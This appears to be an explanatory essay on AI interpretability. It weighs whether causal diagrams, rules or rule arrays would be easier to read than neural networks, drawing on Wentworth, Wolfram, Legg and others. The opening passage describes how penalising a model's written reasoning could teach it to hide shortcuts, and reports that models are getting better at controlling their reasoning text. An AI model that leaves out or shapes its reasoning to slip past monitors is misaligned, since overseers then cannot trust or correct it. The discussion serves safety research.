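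Penalising bad reasoning directly may do more harm than leaving it alone. If developers penalised a model whenever it wrote that it was taking a shortcut, the model could learn to stop taking shortcuts or just to stop mentioning them, since either would avoid the penalty. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic once accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning, and suggests this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's models did.

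A penalty of this kind would cause a different problem from drifting vocabulary. A passage full of "illusions" and "vantage" is hard to read, but it may still contain the steps that led to the answer, and its strangeness at least gives readers a reason for caution. After such a penalty, the text could still be plausible and in good English but no longer faithful, because it would leave out the part of the reasoning that mattered.

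Leaving the reasoning alone is also getting harder. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and training that improves them can also shape the reasoning around them. Pachocki adds that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Early in 2026, OpenAI found it reassuring that models were poor at controlling the content of their reasoning when asked to. By December, the AI Security Institute had found that recent models were better at this, although they still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Its tests gave models explicit instructions, and it published no figures on how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

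## Would a different kind of AI be easier to read?

Developers who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning could try building AI from something other than neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and others have complained that today's systems consist of "giant inscrutable matrices", which are grids of numbers adjusted during training. They have called for a design that is easier to interpret. Candidates include causal diagrams, logical rules and ordinary computer programs. Whether any of them would help depends on what makes neural networks hard to read, which could be their format, their size or what they have learned.

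### A causal diagram without its labels

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the format matters much less than people think. The post's example is a small causal diagram:

- The season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs.
- Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet.
- A wet pavement is slippery.

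The calculations don't use the words that make this diagram look easy to read. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Like MYCIN's rules, it would work just as well with random strings for labels, but nobody could tell what it was about.

Wentworth thinks that interpretability means connecting a system's internal states to things in the world, and that causal diagrams don't do this. A programmer can label a variable "tree", but checking that it really corresponds to trees is as hard as checking a unit in a neural network. He suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because unlabelled units at least don't give people false confidence.

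However, a reader can still learn something from the diagram if its labels, from the season to the slippery pavement, are replaced with the letters A to E. Five variables in a fixed order could have ten arrows between them. This diagram has only five, and each missing arrow rules out a direct effect. A reader can predict, for example, that holding D fixed will stop changes to A, B and C from affecting E. In a densely connected network, every unit in one layer can affect every unit in the next, so the wiring rules out much less.

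Critics also objected that the diagram is readable because a person designed it. People can design a readable neural network too, such as the two-input network with one hidden unit. On this view, deep learning systems are hard to read because they are learned rather than designed. A fair comparison has to hold the task constant, and a causal diagram that could do what a language model does would also have to learn its structure from data, so its variables would have no human-written labels.

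Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Wentworth's post and agreed with its main point but called its title too strong. A system that needs five unlabelled numbers for a task is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither system is readable.

Byrnes has also asked where a readable AI would keep facts such as "tyres are usually black". If programmers write them all into the source code, with exceptions for muddy tyres and so on, the code becomes enormous, as happened with Cyc. Otherwise the program has to learn them. Its learning procedure may be short and clear, as GPT-3's was, but the learned part would contain billions of entries like "node 484280985 affects node 687664334 with strength 0.034". Drawing these as arrows instead of storing them in a matrix would not show what the nodes stood for.

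### The case for large matrices

1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, goes further and argues that large matrices may be the most readable route to general intelligence. The pseudonymous author makes three claims:

- General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became smarter by growing more neurons or packing them more tightly, and neural networks quickly overtook specialised programs that had taken researchers many years to write.
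- Among systems of this kind, matrices are the easiest to study. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and just measuring the strength of one connection is difficult. A researcher can copy a neural network's weights and run the whole calculation again.
- The main difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would need to represent almost everything people write about, so it would be hard to understand at first, whatever its format.

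The first claim rests on what evolution and engineers have found so far. Evolution produced legs but not wheels, although wheels work better on roads. Even if intelligence needs many simple units, computers have these in their transistors, which can run programs that people understand.

The third claim matters most for readers, and some of the earlier experiments bear on it. Sparse transformers used much smaller circuits than equally capable dense ones, and one rule learner needed eight rules for noughts and crosses while another used hundreds. A trained network used waves to do modular addition, which takes one line of Python. The task was the same within each comparison, so its complexity cannot explain the difference. But these tasks are small. In a model of all human writing, the subject matter may leave a lot to understand in any format, and a poor format would add more.

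### What structure can offer

Some very large systems are fairly readable. Nobody knows every part of a game engine or an epidemic simulator, but engineers can find the part they need and change it. People wrote those programs and named their parts, so the programs are only a limited guide to what a machine would learn on its own. But structure can help even without names. A causal diagram comes with a known procedure for calculating probabilities. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running this procedure on a vast diagram it had learned, they would consider it a breakthrough, even if they couldn't name any of the nodes. If they had built the system as a causal diagram, they would know from the start that it worked this way.

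Designers could also build an AI that keeps its goals in a separate module from its knowledge of the world, whereas language models mix the two. People might then be able to check the goals, which could be short, without reading all the knowledge. But a goal such as "don't harm people" has to refer to the AI's concept of a person, so someone would still have to find that concept among the unlabelled parts and check that it was the right one.

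Restricting how people build a system can also let them prove things about it. For example, one procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 5, it gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for starting numbers up to 2⁷¹, but ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open. So nobody can yet prove that a program that repeats the procedure until it reaches 1 will always stop. If a programmer adds a line that ends the program after 1,000 steps, it is trivial to prove that the program always stops.

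A person who wants guarantees should therefore choose an AI's components before building it rather than try to prove things about whatever training produces. But those guarantees may not be the ones people need most. A proof could show that an AI never plans more than ten steps ahead, but not that every ten-step plan is harmless, because harm depends on the world outside the program.

### Finding the explicit form

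If interpretability fully succeeds, it will produce an explicit description of the algorithm a network runs. That description would be a more readable form of the network, and in principle programmers could have written it directly. So it is odd to hope for complete interpretations while dismissing the search for readable AI as hopeless.

An explicit version of a learned system can exist even if no one can find it. Every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but a program that searched for that tree directly might not find it in the lifetime of the universe. Training a neural network first may be the only practical way to discover what the explicit version should contain.

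Supporters of the direct approach reply that training finds the algorithm with a finite amount of computing, even though it proceeds blindly, so people who understood the problem should need fewer steps. Supporters also point to chess, where programmers wrote good rules for evaluating positions by hand before neural networks replaced those rules.

The argument from computing power is weak. Training can improve a network through millions of tiny changes to its weights, but changing one symbol in a program often breaks it, so a search through programs may make no progress with the same amount of computing. The chess example is better evidence, but chess players already knew much of what to look for, such as exposed kings and weak pawns. Nobody has a similar list for most of what a language model has learned. So far, researchers have usually had to train a network first and then translate what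 it learned, as when they turned one network's method for adding binary numbers into Python.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, doubts that a trained system has a method that somebody could describe, an assumption everyone in this dispute shares. To see what training produces, he replaced neural networks with a much simpler system called a "rule array".

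A rule array is a grid of black and white cells, filled in row by row. Each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. In one experiment, each position in the grid used one of two rules, known as rule 4 and rule 146.

| Three cells above | Result under rule 4 | Result under rule 146 |
|---|---|---|
| white, black, white | black | white |
| black, white, white | white | black |
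| white, white, black | white | black |
| black, black, black | white | black |
| any other combination | white | white |

The choice of rule at each position works like a weight in a neural network. The task was to choose the rules so that a pattern starting from one black cell would disappear after exactly 50 steps.

A person can solve this with a single instance of rule 146. Under rule 4, a lone black cell produces another black cell directly below it, so a grid with rule 4 everywhere contains a black column that never ends. The person puts rule 146 at the position where the column should end. The three cells above that position are white, black and white, so rule 146 makes the new cell white and no black cells remain.

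Wolfram's program instead changed the rule at one random position, ran the array, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. After many repetitions it reached 50 steps. Different runs found different solutions, and a few were simple, but most produced complicated patterns that just happened to die out at the right time. The patterns become complicated because the effect of one change depends on which nearby cells are black, and that depends on all the changes above. For example, if rule 146 is next to the black column instead of in it, it creates a second black cell beside the first. Under rule 4, both then disappear in the next row because each has a black neighbour.

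Wolfram found much the same when rule arrays learned to compute logical functions. An array built by hand from a formula had a visible plan, but was considerably larger than the arrays produced by mutation.

Wolfram explains this by "computational irreducibility", which means that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step. On this account, training picks out processes of this kind that happen to give the right answers, much like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of shaping bricks to fit. People can trace each step but should not expect a "global human-level explanation". Forcing a system to be understandable would also make it much less powerful.

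Wolfram holds that every irreducible process still contains "pockets of reducibility", regularities that allow shortcuts. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, for example, but the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. Trained networks must have such pockets too, though the regularities may not concern anything people want to know.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that selection for success alone often produces solutions with no obvious plan. The 50-step task has one starting pattern and one correct result, so an array gains nothing from a method that would also work in other cases. The selection doesn't favour short solutions either. Language models, by contrast, face constant pressure to handle new text. In the word-puzzle experiments, varied training data led networks to develop a reusable variable.

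The search method also mattered. When Wolfram started from a uniform array, tried every possible change and always made the best one, the program found a "mechanical" solution to a similar lifetime task, though the same method got stuck on a harder task. A complicated picture also does not prove that there is no shortcut. The network that multiplied modulo 113 looked messy until researchers reordered the numbers. The experiments do not rule out a similar hidden order in Wolfram's arrays, though there may be none.

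### Does a powerful predictor have to be unreadable?

A theorem offers a more precise reason to expect complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. The theorem says that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, then

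K(p) > n − c

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p* or *n*. In other words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit, it gets every digit of 101010… wrong. For any predictor, a program can produce such a sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have complexity above *n*, because the predictor never learns it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be close to *n* or higher.

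Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, applies this to AI. Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists but would change as it learned until it looked like noise. The theorem would then apply to the trained system, even if the original algorithm fitted on a page. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation". Part of its reasoning is that perfectly compressed data looks random, but trained networks are not perfectly compressed, since several middle layers can be removed from some language models without much harm.

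Complexity in Legg's sense is also different from unreadability. No short program could print Wikipedia, but people can read it because they can find the article they want and ignore the rest. Conversely, the Collatz procedure can be stated in one sentence, but nobody fully understands its behaviour.

Legg's own example of a powerful predictor is easy to describe. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Some programs get stuck forever, so the predictor uses one stored number, the count of programs that never stop producing digits, to determine when to stop waiting. For *n* = 1,000, this number takes up about 1,021 bits, nearly all the predictor's complexity. A person can say exactly what the number stands for but can't work it out or carry out the predictions by hand. The predictor's complexity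 therefore doesn't settle whether people can read it.

The theorem also depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute, since only these require a complex predictor. Legg proves that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. That predictor is too slow to be much help to engineers. After seeing 50 digits, it could need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to guess the next one. Legg notes that a version of the theorem still holds when complexity includes computing time, so predictors that are both fast and general probably have to be complicated. Even then, the theorem would not show whether their parts had clear meanings.

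A second theorem limits what people can prove. Beyond a certain complexity, which Legg puts at roughly 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that complexity. If one could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. This would contradict the first theorem, which shows that no short program can produce such a predictor. The second theorem rules out proofs that a very general predictor is as general as it seems, but not proofs of more modest properties, such as that the predictor always stops within 1,000 steps.

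### Are explainable abilities only what expert systems had?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from the history of AI:

1. Suppose a set of human-readable rules completely describes what a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models.
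4. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

The second step of the argument does not fully support the third. History shows the limits of the expert systems that people actually built, mostly by interviewing specialists, but not of every possible set of rules. Rules that a program learned from examples of soybean diseases had already outperformed rules from plant pathologists. The exact decision tree for a ReLU network also consists entirely of if-then rules, and it has all the network's abilities. Cheng could correctly reply that nobody can read a tree with trillions of leaves, but the argument would then depend on the tree's size rather than on the failure of expert systems.

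Even if sound, Cheng's four steps would show only that no set of readable rules covers everything. They would not show how many valuable abilities such rules could explain, so it would not follow that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture, as Cheng concludes.

Cheng also uses an ancient Chinese story about a butcher called Cook Ding to explain why rules might fail. The right cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and many other interacting factors. No list of if-then rules could cover every combination, so an apprentice has to learn through practice. This is a fair objection to lists of cases, but people can explain things in other ways. In the balance-scale task, for example, one multiplication rule can replace hundreds of cases. People may also be able to learn skills that nobody can put into words by studying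 examples, as the grandmasters' results with AlphaZero's puzzles suggest.

Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful, especially for reducing the most dangerous gaps in people's understanding, but sees no way to complete them with AI's help, because if a larger AI explained a smaller one, someone would then have to explain the larger one. But people can often test an explanation without understanding the AI that produced it. The researchers who predicted a sparse transformer's mistake with brackets could have checked their prediction even if the explanation behind it had come from a machine they did not understand.
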